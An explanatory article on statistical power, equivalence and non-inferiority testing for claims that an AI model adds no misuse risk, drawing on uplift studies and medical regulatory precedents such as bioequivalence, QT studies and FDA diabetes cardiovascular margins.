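# Statistical power and equivalence testing for claims that AI adds no risk

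## What a non-significant difference does and does not show

Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach the conclusion it tests for, given a stated true effect. In an ordinary experiment, this is the chance of detecting that effect. Equivalence testing is a set of methods for showing that any effect is too small to matter. Both are relevant to the claim, often made about new AI models, that a model adds no risk because people with access to it did not do significantly better at a dangerous task than people without it. That inference is often wrong, and how misleading it can be depends largely on the number of participants.

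Evidence on whether AI adds risk comes mainly from uplift studies and capability tests. In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to attempt a task with or without an AI model, then compare how the groups do. The comparison group normally keeps its ordinary tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual control group as having basic internet access but no AI assistance. The AI Safety Institute (2024), a UK government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, also compares the help a model might give bad actors with the help they could get from existing tools such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways, with some counting any gain in human performance and others counting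 only help with harmful tasks. Here uplift means how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, reports that such studies increasingly inform decisions about AI.

In a capability test, evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks, without human users, and count how many it completes. A low score, or one no higher than an older model's, serves as evidence that the new model adds little. Chance affects the score here too, because the evaluators could have asked other questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and gives a formula for how many a test needs to detect a given difference between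 two models. The AI Safety Institute calls automated question sets broad but shallow, and says that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system "safe".

### The statistical terms

Suppose five people attempt a task with a model and five attempt it without one. Three succeed with the model and one succeeds without it. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, which is 60% over 20%, or 3. The model may have tripled people's chances of success, or the more able participants may have ended up in the first group by luck.

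The usual significance test, or difference test, starts by assuming that the model makes no difference (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from no difference as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. For three successes against one, a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, gives a p-value of 0.26. If four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put three or more of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less and a null finding if it is higher.

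A p-value of 0.26 indicates only that the data would not be unusual if the model had no effect. The same data may be equally unsurprising if the effect were large. Nor does the p-value mean there is a 26% chance that the model is harmless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error among 25 common misreadings. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

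A difference test can report an effect that does not exist (a type I error, or false positive) or miss one that does (a type II error, or false negative). The conventional 5% threshold limits only false positives, but when the effect is a harm, false negatives are the more dangerous error. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative, and it can be calculated only for a specified effect size. A study may have high power to detect a tenfold increase and very little to detect a doubling.

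A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated error rate. For three successes against one, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the risk ratio of roughly 0.45 to 20. The approximation is crude with so few people, but it correctly shows that the data are compatible both with a model that halves people's success rate and with one that multiplies it many times over. The 95% means that the method captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses if its assumptions hold, not that any single interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

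### Two groups of five

With groups this small, we can list every outcome and calculate exactly how often the study would detect a real effect. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without the model and 60% with it, a threefold increase that few people would dismiss. Each group can produce zero to five successes, so there are 36 possible outcomes. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would give the AI group at least as many successes as it had.

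| Successes with the model v without | One-sided p-value | Probability if the true rates are 60% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 v 0 | 0.004 | 2.5% |
| 4 v 0 | 0.024 | 8.5% |
| 5 v 1 | 0.024 | 3.2% |
| 3 v 0 | 0.083 | 11.3% |
| 5 v 2 | 0.083 | 1.6% |
| 4 v 1 | 0.103 | 10.6% |
| 3 v 1 | 0.262 | 14.2% |
| The other 29 outcomes | 0.22 or more | 48.1% |

Only the top three rows reach significance. Their probabilities add up to about 14%, which is the study's power, so the study misses a threefold effect six times in seven. The most likely outcome is three successes against one, which matches the true rates exactly, but with that result the test does not come close to rejecting the null hypothesis. The AI group does no better than the comparison group in another 14% of cases, so the study is about as likely to show no advantage as a significant one.

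A null finding from such a study should barely change anyone's mind about whether the model has an effect. If the model makes no difference and both success rates are 20%, a null finding occurs 99.8% of the time. If the model triples the success rate, it still occurs 86% of the time. The ratio of those figures is 1.16, so someone who initially gave the two possibilities even odds should move to about 54% in favour of no effect.

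The test would sometimes miss even the largest possible effect. If the model made success certain, all five people who had it would complete the task, but the difference would still not be significant if two or more people in the comparison group also succeeded. With a 20% baseline success rate, that happens about 26% of the time.

Groups of five are realistic. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies with human participants on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with samples that include 8 participants, 15 small teams, 30 experts and 57 novices. It summarizes each of the three smallest as "no significant uplift" or "no evidence of uplift". These studies differ from the example in design and outcome measures, so the example's 14% does not apply to them. But the example does show why such a summary,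 reported without an interval, leaves open whether AI adds risk.

### The same p-value from two different studies

In one hypothetical experiment, 419 of 2,000 people working with a model succeed, compared with 400 of 2,000 working without one. In another, six of 20 succeed with the model and four of 20 without it. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.46 in both cases, so both results could be reported in the same words, as "no significant difference (p = 0.46)".

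In the large experiment, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. If a rise of five points would be tolerable, this is good evidence that the model's effect is within that limit. The small experiment's interval is much wider, from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 37. It doesn't rule out that the model almost triples a baseline success rate of 20%, or that it lowers the success rate.

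The precision of an estimate depends on the width of its interval, not on whether the interval includes zero. Greenland and colleagues compare an interval from 5 to 40 with one from −5 to 10. Only the first is statistically significant, but the second is less than half as wide and so indicates the size of the effect much more precisely.

Several non-significant results do not establish that there is no effect either. Greenland and colleagues point out that five studies with p-values of 0.10 are each non-significant, but a standard method of combining the p-values gives an overall p-value of 0.01. A reader who only counts the non-significant results would take all five studies as support for "no effect", although together they are evidence against it.

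### Why a difference test rewards weak studies

A difference test suits someone who hopes to show that an effect exists. That person has good reason to recruit more participants and measure carefully, because both make a real effect easier to detect. Someone who hopes to report no effect has the opposite incentive, because a small sample and careless measurement make the test more likely to miss a real effect.

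With the same true rates of 20% and 60%, a study with ten people in each group has a 58% chance of a null finding. With five per group, the chance is 86%. With two, it is 100% whatever the true rates, because even the most extreme result, two successes against none, has a p-value of 0.17. Noise has a similar effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours, which would narrow the gap between the groups and make a reassuring result more likely.

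Fitzgerald (2025), in *Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics*, identifies two faults in using a difference test to defend a claim of no effect: the test starts by assuming that the claim is true, and imprecise estimates make a non-significant result more likely. He counted 279 claims of no effect based on non-significant results in the abstracts of articles published in the top five economics journals from 2020 to 2023. More than 72% were stated without any qualification about significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. When he checked a sample of the underlying estimates, between 36% and 63% could not exclude effects outside a generous band around zero, more because they were imprecise than because they were large.

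A team with a release date may choose a small study in good faith, because it is cheaper and quicker. But Greenland and colleagues note that funders with a stake in the null hypothesis might favour non-significant results, whereas discussions of selective reporting usually assume a preference for significant ones. Some studies have found smaller estimates and more null findings in publications with such funding.

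Stricter significance thresholds can make the problem worse by lowering power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a cut-off of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, to guard against false positives in a young field. With the two groups of five, only five successes against none would then be significant, and power would fall from 14% to 2.5%. The paper also recommends calculating a sample size for the stricter threshold and considering equivalence testing where researchers expect little or no effect. A developer who adopted only the threshold would find it easier to report no uplift.

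### The same mistake in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago. According to *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, a history of the subject, power was still a new idea to many of them in the 1970s. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman et al., 1978) re-examined 71 "negative" trials, meaning trials that had reported no significant benefit from a treatment, and found that many treatments labeled "no different from control" had never had a fair test. Of the 71 trials, 67 had a more than 10% chance of missing a true improvement of 25%, and 50 had a more than 10% chance of missing an improvement of 50%. Confidence intervals calculated from the trials' own results included a 25% improvement in 57 of the trials and a 50% improvement in 34.

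Altman and Bland (1995) gave the best-known description of this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling non-significant trials "negative", because the word implies that a trial has shown there is no difference when usually it has only failed to show that there is one. Their main example was a trial comparing a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100, so the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

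Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after heart attacks, mostly with the drug streptokinase. Only five had statistically significant results, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the drug's value because most of the individual trials had seemed to show no benefit.

In those cases the overlooked effect was a benefit. Altman and Bland argued that caution should work differently for hazards. It is reasonable to withhold a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but where public health is at stake, a lack of clear evidence may not justify doing nothing. They cited pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") from cattle, where people had offered "no evidence" as reassurance. They advised asking first whether anyone had collected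 data at all, and then looking for an estimate of the size of the association with its confidence interval.

In August 2026 Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, again warned scientists against reporting a p-value of 0.05 or more as "no difference". They recommended equivalence testing, which will usually classify a small or noisy study as inconclusive. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, about half of research papers and conference presentations contain this error. The announcement attributes that figure only to "sources", so it is better taken as a sign that the error is common than as a measurement.

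### When a null finding counts

A null finding is substantial evidence against an effect of the size that matters if the study would probably have detected one. Suppose a study has 90% power against that effect and a 5% false-positive rate. A null finding would occur 95% of the time if there were no effect and 10% of the time if there were one of that size, so it multiplies the odds of no effect, relative to an effect of that size, by 9.5. The factor for the two groups of five was 1.16. Evidence can also accumulate across studies. Burton, writing for the health-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, considers it fair to say that a treatment does not work when reviews include so many patients that any remaining effect must be trivially small.

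However, high power at the planning stage does not settle how to read a particular result. A study with 90% power to detect a rise of 20 percentage points might observe a rise of 11. The two-sided p-value against no effect would be about 0.07, so the result would not be significant, but the p-value against a 20-point rise would be about 0.14. The data would therefore fit a 20-point rise somewhat better than no effect, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of one point to a rise of 23. Greenland and colleagues warn against relying on planned power in such cases and recommend using the interval instead. A non-significant result is informative if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, and inconclusive otherwise.

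The conclusion then depends on which effects are large enough to matter, and people can disagree about that while looking at the same confidence interval. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticised a trial for concluding that removing children's adenoids does not prevent further ear infections, when its confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction as large as 18%. The investigators had set out to find a reduction of 25%. If both figures are in percentage points, the trial did rule out the benefit they were looking for, and its conclusion holds for anyone who would operate only for a gain that large. It did not rule out a 15-point reduction, which some parents might consider worthwhile.

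## Stating the claim so that data can support it

To show that a model adds little risk, researchers have to start with the null hypothesis that the added risk is at least as large as a margin they set before seeing the data. The margin is the largest added risk they will accept. They can call the added risk acceptable only if they can reject the null hypothesis. Small samples and careless measurement therefore make the claim harder to support, because researchers can seldom reject the null hypothesis with imprecise data.

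The claim that a model adds no risk always takes the form "the model adds less than this amount of risk", because nobody can show that it adds exactly none. If the margin were zero, a study would pass only if it showed that the model made people worse at the task, and a model with no effect would pass only 5% of the time.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure grew out of work on generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing drug has to show that the copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original, since too little may not work and too much may be toxic. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out how to test this. Let M be the margin, d the observed difference between the products, and SE the standard error of d, which measures how much d would vary by chance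 from one study to the next. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: the true difference is −M or lower, or M or higher.
- Alternative hypothesis: the true difference lies between −M and M.

The procedure tests the two halves of the null hypothesis separately, with one statistic for each limit:

- t₁ = (d + M) / SE
- t₂ = (M − d) / SE

The company can claim equivalence at the 5% level if both statistics reach the critical value. This kind of test is called an equivalence test. The critical value is about 1.645 in a large study and 1.81 in a study of 12 people who each take both products. Running two tests does not push the error rate above 5%, because both have to succeed. If either test fails, the company has shown neither equivalence nor a difference, and Schuirmann notes that a further study of the same products could still show equivalence.

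Before this, companies commonly ran an ordinary difference test and treated a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence if the study's estimated power to detect a difference of M was at least 80%. Schuirmann showed that this rule can penalise precision. In a study of 12 people with a margin of 20 units, an observed difference of 10 passes the old rule if the standard error is 6 but fails if it is 2, because the greater precision makes the difference significant. The two one-sided tests reverse both results, because t₂ is 1.67 in the first case, just short of the critical value of 1.81, and 5 in the second.

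Many users also believed that the old rule had a 5% chance of passing a product whose true difference equaled the margin. Schuirmann calculated that the chance could reach 6% with 12 people and 9.6% with 42, and that the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. A developer who defends a null finding about AI risk by pointing to 80% power relies on the same rule.

### The one-sided test for harm

If only an increase counts as harm, researchers can drop t₁ and keep t₂. This is a non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that the increase is at least M. For an uplift study that counts successes, let x₁ be the number of successes among the n₁ people with the model and p₁ their success rate, and let x₀, n₀ and p₀ be the same quantities for the comparison group. The test can use either the difference between the success rates or their ratio, in which case the margin is a risk ratio, R.

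- Difference: z = [M − (p₁ − p₀)] / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]
- Risk ratio: z = [log R − log(p₁/p₀)] / √[1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀]

The study passes at the 5% level if z is at least 1.645. The second formula uses logarithms because chance errors in a ratio are more symmetrical on a log scale. Both formulas are approximations that become unreliable when there are few successes, and the second can't be calculated if either group has none.

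The previous section described two hypothetical experiments with the same two-sided p-value of 0.46. The table applies both tests to them, with a margin of five percentage points or a risk ratio of 1.25.

| | 419 of 2,000 v 400 of 2,000 | 6 of 20 v 4 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 0.95 points | 10 points |
| Test against a 5-point margin | z = 3.17, p = 0.0008 | z = −0.37, p = 0.64 |
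| Upper end of 90% interval | 3.0 points | 32 points |
| Observed risk ratio | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Test against a ratio of 1.25 | z = 2.83, p = 0.002 | z = −0.32, p = 0.63 |
| Upper end of 90% interval | 1.16 | 3.8 |

The non-inferiority test passes the large experiment comfortably and fails the small one on either scale.

The two margins are interchangeable here only because the baseline rate is 20%, where a rise of five points is the same as a risk ratio of 1.25. If 2% of people succeeded without the model, a five-point margin would allow the rate to rise to 7%, while a risk ratio of 1.25 would allow only 2.5%. The claim therefore has to include both the size of the margin and its scale. The next section covers the choice of scale.

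### Reading the result from a confidence interval

The condition for passing on the difference scale, z ≥ 1.645, rearranges to d + 1.645 × SE ≤ M. The left-hand side is the upper end of the 90% confidence interval, so a one-sided test at 5% passes when this harmful end lies inside the margin. The test uses a 90% interval because that leaves 5% outside each end, and only one end matters here. Applying the rule to a 95% interval gives a stricter test, at 2.5%. For a two-sided equivalence test, the whole 90% interval must fit between −M and M.

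The table below lists several positions an interval can take relative to zero and the margin. Here the margin is a rise of five percentage points, and "significant" means that the 90% interval excludes zero.

| 90% interval for the change, in points | Difference test | Non-inferiority test | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | Not significant | Passes | Any added risk is below the margin |
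| 1 to 4 | Significant increase | Passes | The model adds risk, but less than the margin |
| −9 to −2 | Significant decrease | Passes | The model makes success less likely |
| −2 to 8 | Not significant | Fails | Neither harm nor acceptable safety |
| 1 to 9 | Significant increase | Fails | The model adds risk, perhaps more than the margin |
| 6 to 12 | Significant increase | Fails | The added risk exceeds the margin |

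The interval from 1 to 4 is awkward to report, because the model is both significantly harmful and within the margin. These findings are compatible, since the first comes from testing whether the effect is above zero and the second from testing whether it is below five. Large studies will often produce this result because they can detect very small effects. The researchers should report both findings, because readers may think that the study failed if they see only the first, or that the model adds nothing if they see only the second.

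### Bioequivalence

For generic drugs the conventional limits are 80% and 125%, which are symmetrical on the log scale because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8. The company estimates the ratio of the copy's bioavailability (how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream) to the original's, and the whole 90% interval for that ratio, not just the estimate, has to fit between the limits. If the interval extends by a factor of 1.1 in each direction, for example, the estimate has to lie between 88% and about 114%.

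*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) quotes two hypothetical cases from the European Union's scientific committee on medicines. In the first, the 90% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15. The product passes, and the committee says the company may claim the narrower range that the data support. In the second, the interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20. An ordinary test would find no significant difference because the interval includes 1, but the product fails because the true ratio could be below 0.80. The committee adds that the company could not make the product pass by widening the limits to plus or minus 25% afterwards, since it would obviously have chosen them to fit the data.

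### The heart-rhythm study

Regulators also use a one-sided version for a harm too rare to count directly. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram in which the lower chambers contract and recover. A long QT interval can lead to torsade de pointes, a sometimes fatal rhythm disturbance. Companies usually run a dedicated study of a new drug's effect on the QT interval, typically in healthy volunteers, under FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline that regulators and industry in the United States, Europe and Japan developed jointly.

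The study compares the average QT interval, corrected for heart rate, on the drug and on a placebo at a series of time points, and takes the largest difference. The result is "negative" if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds. A shortening of the QT interval does not count against the drug, and even a statistically significant lengthening can pass. For example, the study is negative if the 90% confidence interval runs from 1 to 7 milliseconds, although that interval excludes zero.

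Regulators become concerned at about 5 milliseconds, because drugs that lengthen the average QT interval by that much or less do not appear to cause torsade de pointes. According to FDA, the 10-millisecond rule gives reasonable assurance that the average effect is no greater than about 5. The formal guarantee is weaker, because the test only limits to 5% the chance of passing a drug whose true effect is 10 milliseconds or more. With a standard error of 2 milliseconds and a single time point, a drug with a true effect of 7 milliseconds would pass about 44% of the time. Anyone who borrows this design for AI should decide whether to set the margin at the level of concern or above it.

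Later revisions kept the 10-millisecond limit and added other ways to meet it. EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), the European Medicines Agency's copy of the accompanying questions and answers, dates a revision on modelling the drug's effect at different blood concentrations to December 2015. Companies can now use this modelling as their main evidence. According to the copy on the website of HHS, the US health department, the upper bound of the two-sided 90% interval should be below 10 milliseconds at the highest clinically relevant exposure. The statistical rule is unchanged, because a two-sided 90% interval and a one-sided 95% interval have the same upper bound.

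When a standard study is not feasible, the answers also let a company argue from all the evidence together that a drug is low-risk, even if its upper bound is 10 milliseconds or more. That conclusion is a judgement, and the company should not present it as a passed test.

A negative study supports only the conclusion that the drug's average effect on one measurement is below a stated limit in the people and at the doses studied. In practice, it lets the company continue with routine heart monitoring in later trials. A positive study usually leads to closer monitoring, but FDA says a positive result does not imply that the drug causes rhythm disturbances. Similarly, uplift studies that use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task can bound the effect on the stand-in, but connecting that effect to the real harm requires separate evidence.

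### What a claim about an AI model has to specify

Claims about added AI risk are usually one-sided, like the heart-rhythm test, because making people worse at a dangerous task is no reason to withhold a model on safety grounds. A two-sided test suits other claims, such as that a new version behaves so much like an old one that the old version's safety results still apply. Even in a one-sided study, researchers should publish both ends of the interval, because a large fall in success may mean that participants did not know how to use the model.

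Unlike "the model adds no biological risk," this claim is specific enough for a study to support or contradict: "Compared with internet search alone, eight weeks' access to version 2.1 of the model, with its refusals removed, raises the share of biology students who complete the test task by less than five percentage points." Each detail limits what the result covers.

The model version includes its safeguards and the tools connected to it. A result for a public version that refuses dangerous requests does not apply to the same model after someone has removed the refusals, and an update may also change the result. The heart-rhythm rule similarly fixes the conditions by referring to the highest clinically relevant exposure.

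The type of user matters because a model might add little for experts, who already know what it could tell them, and much more for beginners. It could also add more for experts, if only they can recognise which of its answers are right. A result for one group does not establish the result for the other, and an average over both may hide a large effect in one.

The claim should describe the task and the outcome separately. Studies of the same task might record whether people finish it, how many steps they complete or how long they take, and a model could speed people up without changing how many finish. If the claim is that none of several measured outcomes shows an unacceptable increase, every outcome has to pass its own test, and researchers can't instead choose one that passed after seeing the results. The heart-rhythm study uses the largest difference for the same reason, since a drug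 should not pass just because its effect was small at most time points.

The time limit alone can determine a study's result. If the task takes a skilled person several weeks and the study lasts an afternoon, nobody will finish, and the difference between the groups will be zero regardless of what the model can do.

### Internet search or models already released

The claim that a model "adds nothing" may mean that it adds nothing over internet search, or nothing over models already released. Suppose 10% of people complete a task using internet search alone, 18% with the best released model and 20% with the new one. With a margin of five points, the new model's two-point increase over the released model is well within the margin, but its ten-point increase over internet search is twice the margin. Two developers could measure these rates perfectly and still truthfully announce opposite conclusions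 because they chose different comparisons.

The two comparisons suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to release one more model may want to compare it with models already released, to see how much it changes what people can already do. Measuring how far AI as a whole has raised the risk requires a comparison group without AI. That group is also useful when a developer's own earlier model is among those already released, because otherwise the developer can cite the risk it has already added as a reason to disregard the total.

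A chain of comparisons with released models can hide a steady rise. If each new model raises the success rate by four points over the one before, every release is within a five-point margin, but after four releases the rate has gone from 10% to 26%. Combining separate studies does not solve this, because their bounds add up. If one study shows that a released model adds less than four points over internet search, and another shows that a new model adds less than four points over the released one, together they show only that the new model adds less than eight points over internet search. To claim less than five, the developer would need bounds that sum to five points or less, or a direct comparison of the new model with internet search.

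A claim about released models also needs a list of them and a date, because developers publish new models and withdraw old ones. A model that only approved customers can use doesn't belong on the list, since most people wouldn't otherwise have access to it. "Internet search" is also becoming less precise, because some search engines now show AI-written answers. A study can test both claims by comparing three groups, one with internet search alone, one with a named released model and one with the new model, provided the researchers decide in advance which claim the release depends on.

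Developers often compare two models by their scores on a capability test. The same reversal of hypotheses applies, but the sample consists of tasks or attempts instead of people.

### Reporting the tightest margin that the data support

Researchers can also report the smallest margin at which the study would have passed, so that readers can compare it with whatever margin they consider acceptable. For a one-sided test, this is the upper end of the 90% interval. It is 3.0 points for the large experiment in the earlier table and 32 points for the small one.

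In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used this inverted form to study whether language models can report changes to their internal workings. He altered a model's internal computation on some runs but not others, and asked the model each time whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that an altered run receives a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. In the largest batch of tests, with 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007.

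This result would have been statistically significant in an ordinary difference test. On the study's other measure of detection, the 95% interval barely excluded zero. Ferrara argued that a difference test is no longer useful with so many runs, and instead reported how large the effect could be. The table gives the margins in percentage points (hundredths of an AUROC unit).

| Margin | p-value of the equivalence test |
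|---|---|
| 0.15 points | below 0.0001 |
| 0.125 points | below 0.01 |
| 0.11 points | below 0.05 |
| 0.10 points | 0.081, so the data do not exclude it |

At the conventional 5% level, the smallest margin the data support is therefore about 0.11 points. Ferrara judges that an advantage of this size would be useless for monitoring a model, which is hard to dispute.

The bound has two limits that would also matter in an uplift study. First, it comes from only two of the eight models Ferrara tested. The batch that covered all eight had only 508 pairs and an interval nearly 19 times as wide, so the study does not bound every model's ability as tightly. Second, the bound covers only chance variation. Ferrara had dropped pairs that contained unreadable answers. When he instead counted those answers as no evidence of detection, the estimate on his other measure moved from 0.0039 to −0.1217, far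 outside its original interval. In an uplift study, the rule for counting participants who drop out could have a similar effect, so researchers should settle it before the study begins.

Campbell and Gustafson explain why the inverted form cannot replace a test. Some margin will always be wide enough for the data to pass, so a researcher who adopts the smallest such margin will claim equivalence every time, however poor the study. If the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the data pass with a margin of 0.51. They also cite a warning that a second study of the same size would confirm a margin chosen this way only about half the time. The smallest passing margin describes the data, and researchers still have to judge separately whether it is small enough.

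To answer that question, a reader needs a margin that does not depend on the results. Campbell and Gustafson argue that this independence makes an equivalence test valid, and that researchers usually guarantee it by fixing the margin in advance. They describe a trial that failed to show that an inhaled insulin was better than its comparator, and for which the company had set no non-inferiority margin. The FDA's reviewer still accepted that the drug was non-inferior, because the upper bound of the 95% interval for the difference in a standard measure of blood sugar was 0.3 percentage points, below the margin of 0.4 that the FDA already used for insulins.

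## Setting the margin: how much added risk counts as acceptable

The FDA already had a standard margin for insulins, but there is none for AI uplift, so researchers have to justify their own. Data can inform the choice, for example by showing how often people already succeed at a dangerous task, but how much extra harm is tolerable is still a judgement.

### How drug regulators justify a margin

Most regulatory thinking about margins concerns lost benefit. When an effective treatment exists for a serious illness, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, a principle set out in ICH E10, the international guideline on choosing control groups. Companies therefore test a new drug against the established one and try to show that it is not much worse. In FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the agency bases the margin on two quantities:

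- M1 is the established drug's whole effect compared with a placebo. A new drug that falls short of the established one by less than M1 still does some good.
- M2 is the largest shortfall that would be clinically acceptable. It is usually smaller than M1 and can never be larger.

FDA used this method for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In pooled placebo-controlled trials, the established drug, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1. FDA took the more cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It then decided on clinical grounds that a new drug should not lose more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 percentage points. The company's trial excluded a rise in the death rate of 1.05 percentage points relative to streptokinase, and FDA approved reteplase.

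The trial had no placebo group, so M1 came entirely from earlier trials. The method works only if the established drug is still as effective as it was then. FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors for heart failure, which reduced deaths in trials that predate several medicines now in standard use. Nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would have the same effect when added to those medicines. If the effect was 10 units in the past but is now only 6, a trial that rules out a shortfall of 10 units does not show that the new drug works at all.

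M2 has attracted more criticism because it rests on judgement. In comments on FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of M2 subjective and argued that a company should only have to meet M1. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA did not redefine M2 in the final version. FDA reasons that if denying patients an effective treatment is unethical, a drug that loses most of that treatment's effect is not an acceptable substitute. But FDA treats M2 more flexibly than M1. It may accept a result slightly beyond M2 if it is well within M1, and it may allow a larger M2 for a drug with another important advantage, such as better safety.

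FDA's guidance explicitly excludes safety trials, although a draft guideline from EMA includes "non-inferiority of risk profiles" among its aims. A drug's margin has an upper limit based on data, M1, because a new drug that lost more than the whole effect would be worse than nothing. The method does not transfer fully to added harm, which has no such limit, so the margin depends on the kind of judgement that M2 requires. Regulators make these judgements for other harms, such as when they set the largest tolerable reduction in the size of honeybee colonies exposed to a pesticide.

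The two-step method would suit a developer that wants to replace one AI safeguard with a cheaper one. M1 would be the amount of misuse the old safeguard prevents, and M2 would be the share of that protection the developer could justify losing.

### Margins in publicly funded trials

Researchers often skip the statistical half of this procedure. Applied Clinical Trials' *Review Highlights Gaps in Publicly Funded Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* describes a review of 114 publicly funded non-inferiority trials in the UK. Among the 58 that set the margin as a difference in risk, the median was eight percentage points, and the middle half ranged from three to 10. Researchers justified the margin in only 62 of the 114 trials, 49 times on mainly clinical grounds and 13 times on statistical grounds. In many trials, they did not check that a treatment at the edge of the margin would still beat a placebo.

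A margin of eight percentage points is common, but that does not make it a sensible default. A margin that is reasonable when 80% of patients recover could be far too wide for an event that happens to one person in 1,000.

### Ruling out heart risk from diabetes drugs

The closest precedent for an AI uplift margin is an FDA rule for a harm that the agency had reason to fear but could not assume. Before the rule, companies could win approval for type 2 diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, although heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes. Bailey (2019) writes in *FDA guidance on cardiovascular risk of antidiabetic therapies* that long-standing concerns about this risk became urgent with findings about the drug rosiglitazone and from ACCORD, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control.

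In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA asked companies to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients on the new drug and a control group. The upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio determined what a company had to do next.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company should run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
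| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA could approve the drug, but would generally require a later trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | FDA could approve the drug, generally without a further cardiovascular trial |

In the second and third cases, approval also depended on the drug's overall balance of benefits and risks. FDA warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was just under 1.8, the interval would start at about 1.25, so the drug would pass the first test despite strong evidence that it increased risk by at least 25%.

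The number of patients matters less here than the number of events, because rare events carry almost all the information about the ratio. If D events divide about equally between two groups of the same size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly 2/√D. A company that wants a 90% chance of passing when its drug has no effect on risk needs a margin, R, whose logarithm is 3.24 standard errors above zero. Of these, 1.96 are for the confidence interval and 1.28 for the 90% power. Rearranging gives:

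D = 4 × 3.24² / (log R)² ≈ 42 / (log R)²

With R at 1.8, the company needs about 122 events, and with R at 1.3, it needs about 611, five times as many. The smaller margin also leaves less room for an estimate that is too high by chance, because with exactly these numbers of events, the estimated ratio has to be below 1.26 in the first case and 1.11 in the second.

If 2% of patients have an event each year, it takes about 6,100 patient-years to observe 122 events and about 30,600 to observe 611. FDA therefore recommended including patients at higher risk, such as older people and those with kidney problems, and expected trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, perhaps two years or more. The two-stage rule let patients use a new drug while the company collected the rest of the events.

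By October 2018 companies had completed outcome trials for eight drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk Assessments* (2018). RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that none of the trials found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by a blocked blood supply. Some found a reduced risk, and FDA approved drugs including Jardiance and Victoza for preventing cardiovascular deaths. The companies had run the trials to rule out harm, and smaller trials would probably have missed these benefits.

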